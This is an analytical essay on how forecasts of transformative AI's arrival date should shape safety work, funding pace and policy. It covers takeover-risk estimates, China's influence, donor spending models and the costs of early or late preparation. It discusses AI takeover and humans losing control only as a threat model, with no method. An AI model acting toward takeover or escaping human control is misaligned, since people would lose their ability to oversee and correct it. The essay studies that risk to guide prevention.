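MacAskill and Taylor expect slower progress if AI arrives late, for two reasons. First, AI could speed up its own development through better software, better chip designs or more chip factories. Software is the quickest to improve and probably the first AI will automate, so an early intelligence explosion would be fast. Second, if each improvement in AI is hard to achieve, automation will arrive later and progress after it will also be slower. Slower progress gives institutions more warning, which helps most with dangers nearly everyone wants to avoid,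 such as pandemics, and least with gradual damage to people's values.

Understanding of the threats should also improve. Researchers have studied some threats, including coups carried out with AI, in depth only in the last few years, and with another decade they might find much better ways to prevent them.

Delaney also mentions some personal and political considerations. Many people in AI safety are early in their careers and will have more influence later. Some projects, possibly including international agreements, need many steps in sequence. Anyone who thinks the Trump administration is unusually unlikely to regulate AI may do better to plan for its successors.

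### How pessimism and optimism change the answer

Two of Delaney's considerations depend on how dangerous a person thinks AI is. An optimist who expects catastrophe only if AI arrives unusually soon should concentrate on that case, while a pessimist who thinks an early arrival is almost hopeless should concentrate on the late scenarios where success is possible.

On the logistic curve, which Delaney cites, effort changes the chance of success, *p*, in proportion to *p*(1 − *p*), so it does the most good when success and failure are equally likely. Suppose a pessimist puts the chance of avoiding takeover at 5% if AI arrives early and 50% if it arrives late. The same effort then does about five times as much good in the late scenario. For an optimist who puts those chances at 50% and 95%, it does about five times as much good in the early one.

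### What a future without takeover would be worth

To compare takeover impact across dates, MacAskill and Taylor each estimated the chance that a future without takeover would be close to the best achievable, and counted anything less as worth roughly nothing. They multiplied four probabilities, each conditional on the earlier steps going well. Extreme concentration of power means fewer than 20 people control nearly all the world's resources. Good enough values would lead people to a near-best future if they reflected well. The last step fails if, for example, people fix their values too early or groups with different values cannot strike good bargains.

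| | Taylor, 2027 | Taylor, 2035 | Taylor, 2045 | MacAskill, 2027 | MacAskill, 2035 | MacAskill, 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extreme concentration of power | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| No other global catastrophe | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Enough people in power have good enough values | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| No failure of reflection or bargaining | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
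| Published value of the future | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |

Taylor's four figures for 2045 actually multiply to 0.157, so 0.14 is slightly too low.

The estimates give a rule for choosing between 2027 and 2035. Work on takeover does more good in the 2027 scenario if

(risk reduction in 2027) × (value in 2027) > (risk reduction in 2035) × (value in 2035)

Dividing the 2035 value by the 2027 value gives 0.27 / 0.21 = 1.29 for Taylor and 0.068 / 0.044 = 1.54 for MacAskill. Aiming at 2027 therefore makes sense only for someone who could reduce takeover risk by at least 29% more in 2027 than in 2035 on Taylor's figures, or 54% more on MacAskill's. Someone who could cut the risk by one percentage point in 2035 would need to cut it by about 1.3 or 1.5 points in 2027 to do as much good.

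Most of this difference comes from the two rows about values and reflection, where the estimates are weakest. Taylor calls the figures in both rows "illegible guesses", and MacAskill is particularly unsure about reflection. If the figures in these rows were the same in 2027 as in 2035, the thresholds would fall from 29% and 54% to about 4% and 6%.

Counting only near-best futures also widens the gap between 2027 and 2035. If a future that fell short were worth half as much as the best one, rather than nothing, Taylor's values for the two years would be about 0.61 and 0.64, a difference of only 5% (ignoring the few futures that end in extinction). Someone content with a decent future therefore has much less reason to favour 2035.

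MacAskill and Taylor had expected later dates to come out best, but changed their minds when they considered China. They acknowledge that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could have ranked 2027 first. They think the more important lesson is that the calculation should include the value of the future.

### How much depends on China

The lower values for 2045 come largely from the assumption that China will have more influence by then. Taylor puts the chance that China gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate every other country, at about 10%, 30% and 50% for the three dates. MacAskill's figures imply 4.5%, 15% and 30%. Both think a Chinese victory would carry about a 50% risk of extreme concentration of power. Taylor thinks the risk from an American victory would be lower, at 22% in 2027 and 7% in 2045.

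The low figures for 2027 look sound. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce about 1/25 as much computing power as Nvidia this year and will probably stay around four years behind until 2030. Export controls keep the most advanced chipmaking machines out of China, and Chinese substitutes are unlikely before 2030. Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, estimates that American AI companies are six to nine months ahead of Chinese ones and have roughly seven times China's computing capacity.

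China's position in 2035 depends a lot on American policy. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* acknowledges that an intelligence explosion in the 2030s would favour China. It predicts that China will make significant numbers of its own advanced chips in the early 2030s if the US enforces its export controls as poorly as before, but that strict enforcement could delay China's independence in chipmaking until the late 2030s. Ord worries that the controls may backfire, because they give China a reason to build its own industry and 13 years to get good at it. Nobody has comparable evidence about 2045.

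The second and third rows below show Taylor's figures recalculated without the rise in Chinese influence. The second row keeps China's chance of a decisive advantage at 10% and adds the difference to the US's chance. The third row also raises the 2045 figures for values and reflection to their 2035 levels, since Taylor lowered the figure for values partly because of China.

| Assumption | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
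|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor's figures, multiplied exactly | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.16 |
| China's chance stays at 10% | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| The same, with values and reflection in 2045 as in 2035 | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

So the assumption could account for most of the gap between 2035 and 2045, but only if it also explains the pessimism about values and reflection. Taylor is also pessimistic about these because AI may spread persuasive but harmful ideologies. Dropping the assumption weakens the case for 2027, because it makes 2035 more valuable and raises the extra risk reduction a person would need to achieve in 2027 from 29% to 43%.

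The effect of Chinese leadership on the world's values is also disputable. MacAskill credits Taylor with the argument that a state that tightly controls information might protect its people better against such ideologies. If so, a Chinese lead would be less harmful than it appears from the other rows.

### Who should aim at which date

MacAskill and Taylor think experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately may well meet the 29% or 54% threshold, and should focus on the shorter timelines. Funders probably can't, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars effectively before the end of 2027, so they should focus on timelines closer to 2035.

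For people trying to improve the future beyond preventing takeover, MacAskill and Taylor tentatively recommend focusing on scenarios where AI arrives in 2045. They expect takeover to be less likely if AI arrives later, but don't know whether people will be able to improve the future more or less by then. Their recommendation is therefore stronger if you think takeover is likely. If the chance of avoiding it is 50% in 2027 and 75% in 2045, an equal improvement is worth 50% more in 2045. If the chance is already 90% in 2027, the gain cannot exceed 11%, and losing access to the leading companies could easily outweigh it.

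The type of project matters too. Policy work inside AI companies and detailed plans that use existing safety techniques can produce results within months. Projects that take much longer include teaching school students about AI risk, supporting a candidate for state office who may one day reach Congress, and helping to build an AI safety field in China. Delaney thinks work on US government policy is useful whether AI arrives early or late.

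People with the same forecast should therefore often make different choices. Delaney suggests that employees of leading AI companies concentrate on very early dates and school students on later ones. For the field as a whole, Delaney leans slightly early and suggests planning around the 30th percentile, the date by which AI is forecast to have a 30% chance of arriving. In Kokotajlo's forecast from early 2026, that date was 2029, about a year before the median.

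### Slow projects and a different world

In the essay for Forethought, Ord argues that specialists neglect work that takes five years or more. Some of the best projects are slow. In 2009, Ord and MacAskill launched Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate much of their income, and more than 10,000 people have since joined. Ten years ago, Ord had not heard of AI governance, a field Allan Dafoe was then trying to found. It now has hundreds of practitioners.

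Ord nearly didn't write *The Precipice*, a book about the largest risks to humanity, because he feared that AGI was too close. He now thinks it was one of the best things he has done. A new book takes about five years to have an effect. On Ord's forecast, it would keep about 80% of its value. On Kokotajlo's forecast, with its median in 2030, a book begun in early 2026 would have kept less than half.

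Slow projects may pay off too late, and Ord accepts that neglect may also favour direct work now. If a slow project keeps 80% of its value, it must be more than 1.25 times as good as a quick one to be the better choice. If neglect also triples the value of the quick one, that threshold rises to 3.75 times. Ord guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it will remain the best about half the time, because people's best options are often several times better than their second best.

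The most useful work would also be different if transformative AI arrived later, because the world would have changed more. If it arrived in 2028, Ord would expect the same American president and mostly the same companies and technology as today. By 2035, a financial crash might have ruined today's leading AI companies, or China might have invaded Taiwan and cut off the West's main source of advanced chips. The technology could be different too, since the transformer, the design behind today's language models, did not exist nine years before Ord wrote. Mass unemployment might have made voters demand rules that no legislature would consider today.

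Ord therefore advises people with later dates in mind to be less attached to plans that depend on particular companies or politicians, and more open to ideas that would fail now. They should also spend less time following the daily news about which company is ahead.

### Multiplying leverage by probability

To choose a project, a person needs both the probability of each scenario and their leverage in it. Multiplier's *Timelines to what?*, by Trevor Levin of the funder Coefficient Giving, combines the two, using the dates of the most important decisions about AI rather than the date of a technical milestone. Greenblatt estimated that 15% of the importance lay before 2029, 25% in 2029–2032, 20% in 2033–2036 and 40% later. Compared with work in 2029–2036, Levin gave work before 2029 three times the leverage and work after 2036 a third of the leverage. Multiplying Greenblatt's percentages by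 these weights and rescaling to 100% gives 44%, 24%, 19% and 13% for the four periods.

Levin applies this to someone deciding whether to spend 2027 and 2028 on a master's degree that would make them 40% more effective until 2036. On Greenblatt's figures alone, the student would miss the first 15% of the importance but have 1.4 times the effect on the next 45%. That makes the degree worth 63, compared with 60 for starting work immediately. With leverage included, the degree is worth about 60 and starting immediately is worth 87. Levin took the weights from a 2024 staff survey that asked a slightly different question, and says they may be completely wrong.

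The table below applies two forecasts from early 2026 to the same periods. Kokotajlo gives about a 28% chance that AI arrives before 2029, 48% that it arrives in 2029–2036 and 24% that it arrives later. Ord's figures imply roughly 10%, 35% and 55%. The leverage weights for direct work are Levin's, and the other two sets are invented to follow MacAskill and Taylor's advice. Each result is leverage multiplied by probability, for a project that helps only if AI arrives in that period.

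| Type of work | Leverage in the three periods | Kokotajlo's forecast | Ord's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct work against takeover | 3, 1, 1/3 | 84, 48, 8: before 2029 | 30, 35, 18: 2029–2036 |
| Funding work against takeover | 1, 2, 1 | 28, 96, 24: 2029–2036 | 10, 70, 55: 2029–2036 |
| Improving a future without takeover | 1, 1.5, 2 | 28, 72, 48: 2029–2036 | 10, 53, 110: after 2036 |

A researcher who accepts Ord's forecast is nearly indifferent between the first two periods. Raising the chance of arrival before 2029 from 10% to 12% would change the choice, and many forecasters changed their estimates by more than that in November. The funder's choice is much less sensitive to the forecast. Even with a 50% chance of arrival before 2029 and a 35% chance in 2029–2036, the middle period would still score higher, by 70 to 50.

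## When to spend money

A funder who follows MacAskill and Taylor's advice to concentrate on AI arriving around 2035 still has to decide how much to spend this year. Donors can save money for later, which they can't do with researchers' time. Spending now can help even if AI arrives soon, while invested money may double or grow tenfold but be spent too late to help.

### A donor with two chances to spend

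Suppose a donor has $100 million and can spend it at the end of 2026 or the end of 2031. Investments double between those dates. There is a 20% chance that dangerous AI arrives before the end of 2031 and makes saved money useless. In early 2026, Ord gave about the same chance of transformative AI within five years. The first $5 million of total spending achieves nothing, and each doubling after that adds 10 points of benefit.

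| Spent now | Spent in 2031 | Benefit if AI arrives first | Benefit if it does not | Expected benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $200 million | 0 | 53.2 | 42.6 |
| $40 million | $120 million | 30 | 50 | 46 |
| $100 million | Nothing | 43.2 | 43.2 | 43.2 |

The best choice is to spend $40 million now. In general, the best share to spend now is

*p* × *g* / (*g* − 1)

where *p* is the chance that AI arrives first and *g* is the factor by which investments grow. If *p* were 40%, the donor should spend $80 million now. If investments grew tenfold and *p* stayed at 20%, the figure would be $22 million. Higher returns favour saving, but however high they go, the share to spend now never falls below 20% in this example.

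### Two early models

An early toy model treats all donors to AI safety as one donor with a fixed amount of capital. Once a decade for two centuries, the donor chooses how much to spend on safety research and invests the rest. Spending produces research instantly. The outcome is good if the donor has funded enough research by the time AGI arrives, and otherwise everyone dies. The date of AGI and the amount of research needed are both uncertain, with long right tails.

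The donor in this model aims to maximize the welfare from whatever money is left after AGI, not just the chance of survival. This welfare rises with the logarithm of the amount left.

| Median date of AGI | Best spending rate |
|---|---|
| About 2050 (the main case) | Peaks near 3% of capital a year |
| Ten years away | 5% a year for the first decade, then 1 to 2% if AGI has not arrived |
| 100 years away | Nothing for 50 years, then about 1% a year |

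The best spending rate was higher when AGI was expected sooner, but it never went above 5%. One reader objected that the model overvalued leftover money, since a safe AGI would make the future so good that a donor's remaining capital would hardly matter. A previous version of the model, which only minimized the chance of extinction, also favored faster spending on shorter timelines, but the donor spent far more each decade and sometimes spent everything. The link between shorter timelines and faster spending is therefore more reliable than the 5% figure.

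The second model, from Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, has three main variables: money, research and influence. Research includes technical knowledge, trained researchers and safe AI models. Influence means control over how developers build AI, whether through personal contacts or through laws. With the inputs Cook chose, the stock of research, *R*, changes at the rate

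d*R*/d*t* = *x*<sup>0.3</sup> − 0.03*R*

where *x* is yearly spending on research. Doubling *x* produces only 23% more new research that year, so it is better to spread the money over many years than to spend it all at once. Existing research loses about 3% of its value a year as technology changes. Influence fades much faster, losing half its value in under three years, and it also gets more expensive as other people compete for it.

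Research and influence together determine how prepared the world is. The chance that AGI goes well rises with preparedness along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. Cook and Corlouer multiplied this chance by the probability of AGI arriving at each date, added up the results with a small discount for other disasters, and searched for the spending schedule that gave the highest total.

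The table gives the best average spending rate for 2022–2030. The figures in brackets are the gain over spending a constant 4% a year.

| Difficulty of making AGI safe | Median 2030 | Median 2040 | Median 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% (38%) | 18% (18%) | 15% (12%) |
| Medium | 30% (39%) | 12% (15%) | 10% (12%) |
| Hard | 35% (12%) | 8% (6%) | 5 to 6.5% (2%) |

Cook and Corlouer estimated that donors worried about AI risk were spending at most 3% of their capital a year at the time. The best spending schedule was usually 5 to 15% better than the simple rule of spending only what the investments earned.

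These are relative gains. With standard inputs, the discounted chance of success was about 0.32, so a 15% gain would be about four percentage points. In this model, the amount of money donors had mattered more than when they spent it. Halving the amount cut the chance to 0.22.

### Why the models differ, and what critics said

Cook and Corlouer's rates are higher partly because they placed no value on money left over after AGI. Their donor also loses more by waiting, because research takes years of steady spending and influence becomes more expensive, whereas money in the toy model can buy any amount of research at the last moment. They also assumed the donors' funds would initially grow by 20% a year, so a donor could spend 12% and still end the year richer.

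The model has about 40 inputs, which were rough. Cook spent at least five minutes thinking about each, "sometimes no more". In a later version, Cook let nearly all of them vary at random and looked for spending schedules that did well across the range. The best constant spending rate was 4 to 6% a year. If the rate could change once, the best schedule was about 8% until 2030 and 6% afterwards. The run used few samples, but it suggests donors in 2022 should have spent perhaps two or three times as much as they did, rather than ten times.

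Critics also questioned the assumption of a single funder. A donor who controls only part of the money has to consider how others will respond. *Being specific about empirical beliefs that push for more patience* describes a simple case in which an impatient donor funds every project above a fairly low standard, including the excellent ones that a patient donor would have chosen. Because those projects are already funded, the patient donor saves their money. Cook replied that people who fund work on AI risk share a goal and so behave enough like one funder. This reply was more plausible in 2022 than it is now.

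Other readers suspected that spending much faster would give the movement a reputation for extravagance, or that donors were already funding every good project they could find. Cook and Corlouer thought the biggest weakness was that they had left out research paid for by anyone else.

The inputs also soon became outdated. Cook and Corlouer counted $32.3 billion of wealth in the effective altruism movement. More than half of it belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed the following month.

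### What donors spend now

According to one informal estimate, made before Anthropic listed its shares, AI safety charities were spending about $1 billion a year, or 1 to 2.5% of the $40 to $100 billion that donors might eventually provide. That rate was no higher than in 2022. But most of the money was in Anthropic shares that their owners could not freely sell, so donors with cash were spending a larger share of what they had.

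Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, said in Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* that donors with money available should probably spend it faster, and that his organisation was trying to do so. He expects fewer cheap, urgent gaps to fill once more money arrives, and he wants to build organisations that can use that money.

Recent experience partly supports him. Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety team tripled its staff and raised its grants from $40 million in 2024 to more than $140 million in 2025, and one of its grantmakers thought each dollar still did about as much good as before. A shortage of people to assess grants had limited spending more than a shortage of good projects had. This doesn't show that donors could spend $10 billion a year equally well.

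### How Anthropic's shares change the problem

Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that the company plans to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund, which would be worth $75 billion at that valuation. Its seven founders have said they will give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion. Many employees also intend to give. The money will go to many causes, including global health and animal welfare as well as AI safety.

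If other donors bring more money later, the problem will be less neglected then, so donors who can spend now have a reason to spend sooner. In the two-period example, if other donors will bring $200 million to the same problem in 2031, the original donor should spend $80 million now instead of $40 million. If they will bring $300 million or more, the original donor should spend everything now.

But the money may not arrive. *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) used the share price from before the listing. The pledge's value rose by about 40% in four weeks, and it could fall as quickly. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) notes that the pledge does not bind the founders, and that the public benefit fund and the company's donation-matching scheme for employees also depend on the share price. Charities have previously counted on money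 that did not arrive. When FTX money seemed plentiful, some people left their jobs to start AI safety projects, then had to compete for much less.

Donors may also give slowly. Berger estimates the charitable assets linked to Anthropic and OpenAI at perhaps $400 billion, and thinks it reasonable to assume their owners will spend about 10% a year, or $40 billion. In the same discussion, the Stanford political theorist Rob Reich pointed out that wealthy people have usually given only 1 to 1.5% a year, which would be $4 to $6 billion. Reich worries that new donors will leave their money in donor-advised funds, which give donors the tax benefit immediately but set no deadline for passing the money to charities. Berger is less concerned because he believes these funds pay out around 20% a year on average.

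Pollard reports that many Anthropic employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until next spring. If Christiano is right that a takeover could become possible between May and November 2027, those employees will have a few months at most to turn their shares into useful work. AI shares are likely to be worth most if AI advances quickly, which is when donors would have least time to spend the proceeds.

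### Whether to save for an intelligence explosion

MacAskill thinks large donors should keep most of their money for the intelligence explosion itself, and he and Tom Davidson discuss the case for this in Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*. They think a donor who takes transformative AI seriously should expect investments to grow perhaps 10 to 100 times, because markets have not priced it in. They also argue that donors don't have to spend their money before AGI arrives. Charities now struggle to grow because good staff are hard to find, but a donor could later buy AI labour instead, for neglected work such as pandemic defences or research on how AI systems work internally.

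*Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* (Carol N, 2026), published by the charity funding platform Manifund, disagrees with MacAskill about how quickly large donors should give. It reports that a draft by MacAskill suggested a large donor might give away 5% of their budget before the end of 2029. Manifund favours 30 to 50%. Spread over the roughly three and a half years from August 2026, that is about 1.5% a year for MacAskill and 9 to 14% for Manifund.

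Carol N's main argument against waiting is that other donors' money will grow just as fast, since many of them already hold AI shares. Suppose a donor has $1 billion, which would be half of all giving this year. If the donor waits and it grows to $10 billion, the $100 billion a year that other donors are waiting to give might have grown to $1 trillion, so the donor's share would be about 1%. On this reasoning, waiting would be worthwhile only if charitable spending as a whole then did 50 times as much good.

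The figure of $100 billion a year is probably too high. If the owners of $400 billion gave 1.5% a year, they would give $6 billion, or $60 billion after the same tenfold growth. The donor's share would then be about 14%, which is still much less than half. MacAskill could answer that AI labour would create far more useful things to buy, so a small share of later spending might achieve more than a large share of today's.

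In one version of Cook and Corlouer's model, donors got six months' warning of AGI and could spend 10% of their money in that time, which raised the measure of success by 36%. With a year's warning and 20% of the money, it rose by 56%. Being able to spend late was therefore valuable, but it also raised the best rate of spending beforehand. However, a reader found a mistake that makes both results unreliable. The model raises spending to different powers before and during the warning, so whether early or late spending looks better can depend on whether spending is measured in dollars or millions of dollars.

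Carol N also thinks MacAskill's plan relies on a world in which people have already lost much of their influence. Giving AI systems hundreds of billions of dollars to solve alignment sounds to Carol N rather like letting AI take over. A donor could instead use today's AI for good causes while people still control it. The objection is strongest if nobody can tell whether the AI workers are trustworthy, and donors who could check would have much more reason to wait.

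The two sides agree most about grants that make later giving more effective. MacAskill thinks these will often be the best use of money now. Carol N agrees, but says most ordinary grants do this too, because new organisations need time to find out what works and to earn trust, and funders need practice. MacAskill worries that philanthropy might depend on real-world lessons that no amount of AI labour could speed up. If it does, a donor who saved nearly everything would have a huge budget in 2030 and few organisations ready to use it.

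Some commenters doubted the investment returns. One, replying to Manifund, argued that if such returns were easy to predict, everyone would already be buying the same shares. In the two-period example, the returns matter less than one might expect. Even with tenfold growth, the donor should save everything only if the chance that the money will come too late is below about 12%.

So the dispute depends mostly on that chance, which differs from the chance of AGI arriving. MacAskill can believe AGI is coming soon and still save, because he expects money to be useful during and after the explosion. Mowshowitz, quoted by a commenter, thinks money will be far less useful by then, because people will either have lost control already or be succeeding with more funding than they need. He adds that buying AI shares may hasten the danger.

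Carol N traces this difference to MacAskill's views about the futures in which humanity survives. If those futures vary enormously in value, a donor might do more good by improving them than by making survival more likely, and ways to improve them may become clearer once the explosion begins. By the estimates in the previous section, MacAskill thinks a future without takeover has only about a 4 to 7% chance of being close to the best achievable. Someone who expects most such futures to be good has much less reason to save.

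The case for saving is also weaker for small donors, as Forethought acknowledges, and for projects that money can't speed up. One commenter gave the examples of pilot factories and crop trials under nuclear winter conditions.

### Donors who do not fund AI work

Short AI timelines may also matter to people who give to global health or animal welfare. In *Do short AI timelines demand short Giving timelines?*, ScienceMon (2025) writes as a biologist who has pledged to give to charity and has no plans to work on AI. If superintelligence goes badly, the biologist won't be around to help anyone in 2040. If it goes well, few people will need help. Either way, it seems better to give to global health now.

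The same reasoning affects which projects to choose. Pain relief helps at once, whereas schooling or an animal welfare law produces benefits for decades. Suppose a slow project produces one unit of benefit a year for 30 years, and a fast one produces 8 units in the first year and nothing later. If the benefits of the slow project stop when AI transforms the world, its expected value depends on how likely that transformation is each year.

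| Yearly chance of transformation | Slow project | Fast project |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30 | 8 |
| 5% | 15.7 | 8 |
| 10% | 9.6 | 8 |
| 20% | 5 | 8 |

A donor who expects AI soon should therefore give more weight to quick benefits, but in this example the slow project remains better even at a 10% yearly chance. A donor could also prepare a list of fast projects to fund if it became clear that AGI was about a year away.

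Caleb Maresca, replying to ScienceMon, doubted that the future would be so simple. If AI replaced most workers, billions of people without savings might need help, while people who owned capital grew richer. Animals might still suffer in a future that was good for humans. In either case, a donor who had saved could do more. Cook answered that capital probably won't be useful, because the most likely result of AGI is that humans lose power or die out. Even in the good outcomes, he added, the economy may be nothing like today's.

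Jackson Wagner raised a different objection, aimed mainly at very large funders. He thought it would be "almost" a parody for a funder to become convinced that AI was about to transform the world and respond only by rushing money into short-term welfare. The funder could try to influence the transformation instead. Wagner suggested projects that might help both now and later, such as speeding up the approval of new medicines and getting them to poor countries. Some slow projects could also become more valuable if AI is near. For instance, if AI is about to solve the technical problems of growing meat without animals, laws may become the main obstacle, and campaigners need to start early to change them.

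Saving lives is harder to classify as fast or slow. A mosquito net wears out within a few years, but a child it saves from malaria may live for decades. If AI goes well, that child might live longer and in much better conditions than anyone can now expect, so the arrival of AI could raise the value of the net.

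## What it costs to plan for the wrong date

A donor who misjudges when dangerous AI will arrive wastes some money. Governments, AI companies and campaigners can make worse mistakes. Preparing too early can leave behind laws that are hard to repeal, and preparing too late can allow a permanent disaster.

### If the early date passes

People who warn of an early date risk their credibility. Clark (2025), a co-founder of Anthropic who expected powerful AI soon, raised this problem in *Import AI 405*. Advocates might publicise particular misuses of AI to get policymakers' attention. If those misuses did not follow, officials would take less notice of the next warning. Some officials are already sceptical. David Sacks, who advises President Trump on technology, said "I think this is becoming a panic" in an interview for CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026).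 If 2027 and 2028 pass without incident, many people will think Sacks was right, even if the true chance of an early arrival was 20%.

Haste can also lead to bad deals. American states have led the regulation of AI so far, and politicians in Washington are debating whether federal law should override them. A campaigner who expects dangerous AI in 2027 might accept an override in return for a weak federal law now. If dangerous AI didn't arrive until 2040, the states would have spent 13 years unable to improve on that law. Dario Amodei instead thinks a federal law should mainly set a minimum standard and leave states free to go further in most areas, as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

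Researchers may abandon good projects too soon. Suppose a project would produce 1 unit of benefit in 2027, 2 in 2028 and 4 in 2029. Its leader could drop it, spend four months looking for a faster one, and then produce 2 units a year. Switching gains a third of a unit if AI arrives at the end of 2027 or 2028, but loses 1.7 units if AI arrives at the end of 2029. Switching is worthwhile only if the leader is more than 83% sure that AI will arrive by the end of 2028.

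The most dangerous response to an early date is to build AI faster. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read Anthropic's October prospectus as a plan to have AI improve itself and a warning that the company would otherwise lose to its rivals. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) defended the company's refusal to stop alone. Stopping alone would be a bad bet if, for example, Anthropic thinks there is an 80% chance that things go well if it builds powerful AI quickly, but only a 60% chance if a rival does.

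This argument leaves out how one company's participation affects the race. If the company has a one-in-three chance of finishing first, joining raises the chance of a good outcome from 60% to about 67%. But if joining makes everyone hurry, and the hurry lowers that chance by more than seven points, the company would do more good by staying out. Someone who is sure that rivals will finish in 2027 anyway will think the extra hurry does little harm. If they are wrong, they may help speed up an arrival that would otherwise have been slow. Racing may not secure a lead either. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the method used to train any superhuman AI researcher (SAR) built soon, and perhaps the model itself.

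### If AI arrives before anyone is ready

A government with trained inspectors and reliable tests can stop one dangerous model and leave the harmless ones alone. Without those inspectors and tests, it has to stop every model or none. It also could not check whether companies or other countries were obeying an emergency order.

Governments are unlikely to build that capacity quickly. Amodei's June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compared politicians facing AI to Treebeard, the character in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. Eleven weeks later, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) found no new laws and no real enforcement. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower progress in AI capabilities so that work on the risks could keep up. The leading companies signed an accord at the White House later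 that month, but it was voluntary.

### When early preparation breaks even

The invented figures below are losses, so lower is better. An early arrival does 100 units of damage without preparation and 30 with it. Preparing for an early arrival adds 10 units of loss, whenever AI arrives. The table leaves out the loss from preparing for a late arrival, which is the same in both rows.

| | AI arrives early | AI arrives late | Expected loss if early arrival has a 20% chance |
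|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare for early arrival | 40 | 10 | 16 |
| Do not prepare for early arrival | 100 | 0 | 20 |

Preparing costs 10 units whenever AI arrives, and prevents 70 units of damage if it arrives early. Preparing therefore breaks even when the chance of early arrival is 10/70, or about 14%. Different assumptions change this threshold a lot.

| Assumption | Break-even chance of early arrival |
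|---|---|
| As above | 14% |
| Half the money spent would also have been useful for a late arrival | 8% |
| A false alarm costs another 15, because people stop listening | 29% |
| Preparing costs 30 | 43% |
| There is so little time that preparing prevents only 20 units of damage | 50% |

Averaging the estimates of an early and a late forecaster gave a 16% chance of arrival within three years. At that probability, ordinary preparation is just worthwhile, but expensive preparation is not. Someone who puts the chance at 50% should accept both. People may therefore agree about the date but disagree about a policy because they have different views of what it would cost or achieve.

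### What it is worth to wait for better evidence

Suppose a government faces a 20% chance that AI will arrive early, but could find out for certain before deciding whether to prepare. It would prepare only if AI were arriving early, and its expected loss would fall from 16 to 0.2 × 40 = 8. The information is worth the difference, 8 units, so the government should pay no more than that for it. That is nearly as much as the preparation costs, so good forecasts and tests are worth a lot.

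They are worth this much only if they come in time. If the government waits, and *q* is the chance that an early arrival gives enough warning to prepare, the expected loss is

0.2 × (40*q* + 100(1 − *q*)) = 20 − 12*q*

Waiting is better than preparing now only if *q* is more than one in three. If the chance of early arrival were 40%, *q* would have to be more than 75%. If the evidence arrives at the same time as the event, *q* is zero and waiting is as bad as never preparing.

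The *International AI Safety Report*, published in February 2026 with contributions from over 100 experts, calls this problem the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, but evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Policymakers who act early may commit to measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive evidence leave society exposed. That report does not recommend a solution, because policy recommendations are outside its scope.

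Recent experience suggests that warnings may come late. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compared successive versions of Anthropic's prospectus. On 26 October the company warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its progress until afterwards. A week later, it added that this had already happened. Benchmark scores lag behind progress because a model can be tested only after the research behind it is finished.

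Measurement also takes time. METR's staff spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic. At the current doubling time of 3.6 months, AI time horizons grow by more than 60% in that time.

*We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (Irving, 2026) argues that people will not resolve the most basic disputes about AI safety until it is too late to change course. Irving, a former chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50% and wants a pause now. The argument is strongest for questions that nobody can test in advance, such as how a superintelligence would behave once it could overpower people.

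It is weaker for the speed of progress. METR published its findings before any SAR existed. If Lifland and colleagues are right that one will probably arrive during 2027, governments had two to fourteen months' warning. That might be enough time to pass an already drafted law, but probably not to create an inspectorate.

### Measures that help at any date

Measures that are useful whenever AI arrives avoid much of this problem. In March 2025 Clark wrote that everything he had advocated so far was of this kind, which he called "no regret" actions. These included independent testing of AI systems, government monitoring of AI's effects on the economy, better security at AI companies, and investment in chip factories and electricity.

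Clark worried that these would "almost certainly not" be enough if powerful systems arrived in late 2026 or 2027. The stronger measures he considered would be costly if those systems came later.

| Measure | Possible cost if AI comes late |
|---|---|
| Extreme security at the leading companies | Progress slows, staff find the work unpleasant, and companies may later abandon strict security altogether |
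| Compulsory testing by outsiders before release | Development becomes harder, and there may be a backlash like the one against SB 1047, a proposed AI law in California |
| Loud warnings about specific misuses | Officials stop listening if the misuses do not happen |

Clark had no firm answer, and warned that publicising a misuse could inspire someone to try it, whenever AI arrives.

Clark's categories overlap. Building up independent testers is a "no regret" action, but it also makes compulsory testing easier to introduce later, so a government can spend a little now to make it easier to act quickly. More chips and electricity are an odd choice for the "no regret" list, because they could bring dangerous AI closer. Twenty months after Clark set out these categories, Amodei, who runs the company Clark helped to found, proposed compulsory outside testing.

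Some campaigners for an AI pause think people spend too much time on timelines. They argue that plans that change with every new forecast were too fragile already. They think pausing the most advanced AI until it is safe to continue makes sense across a wide range of possible dates. Others reply that forecasts have persuaded officials to take AI seriously, and that better forecasts could still change important decisions.

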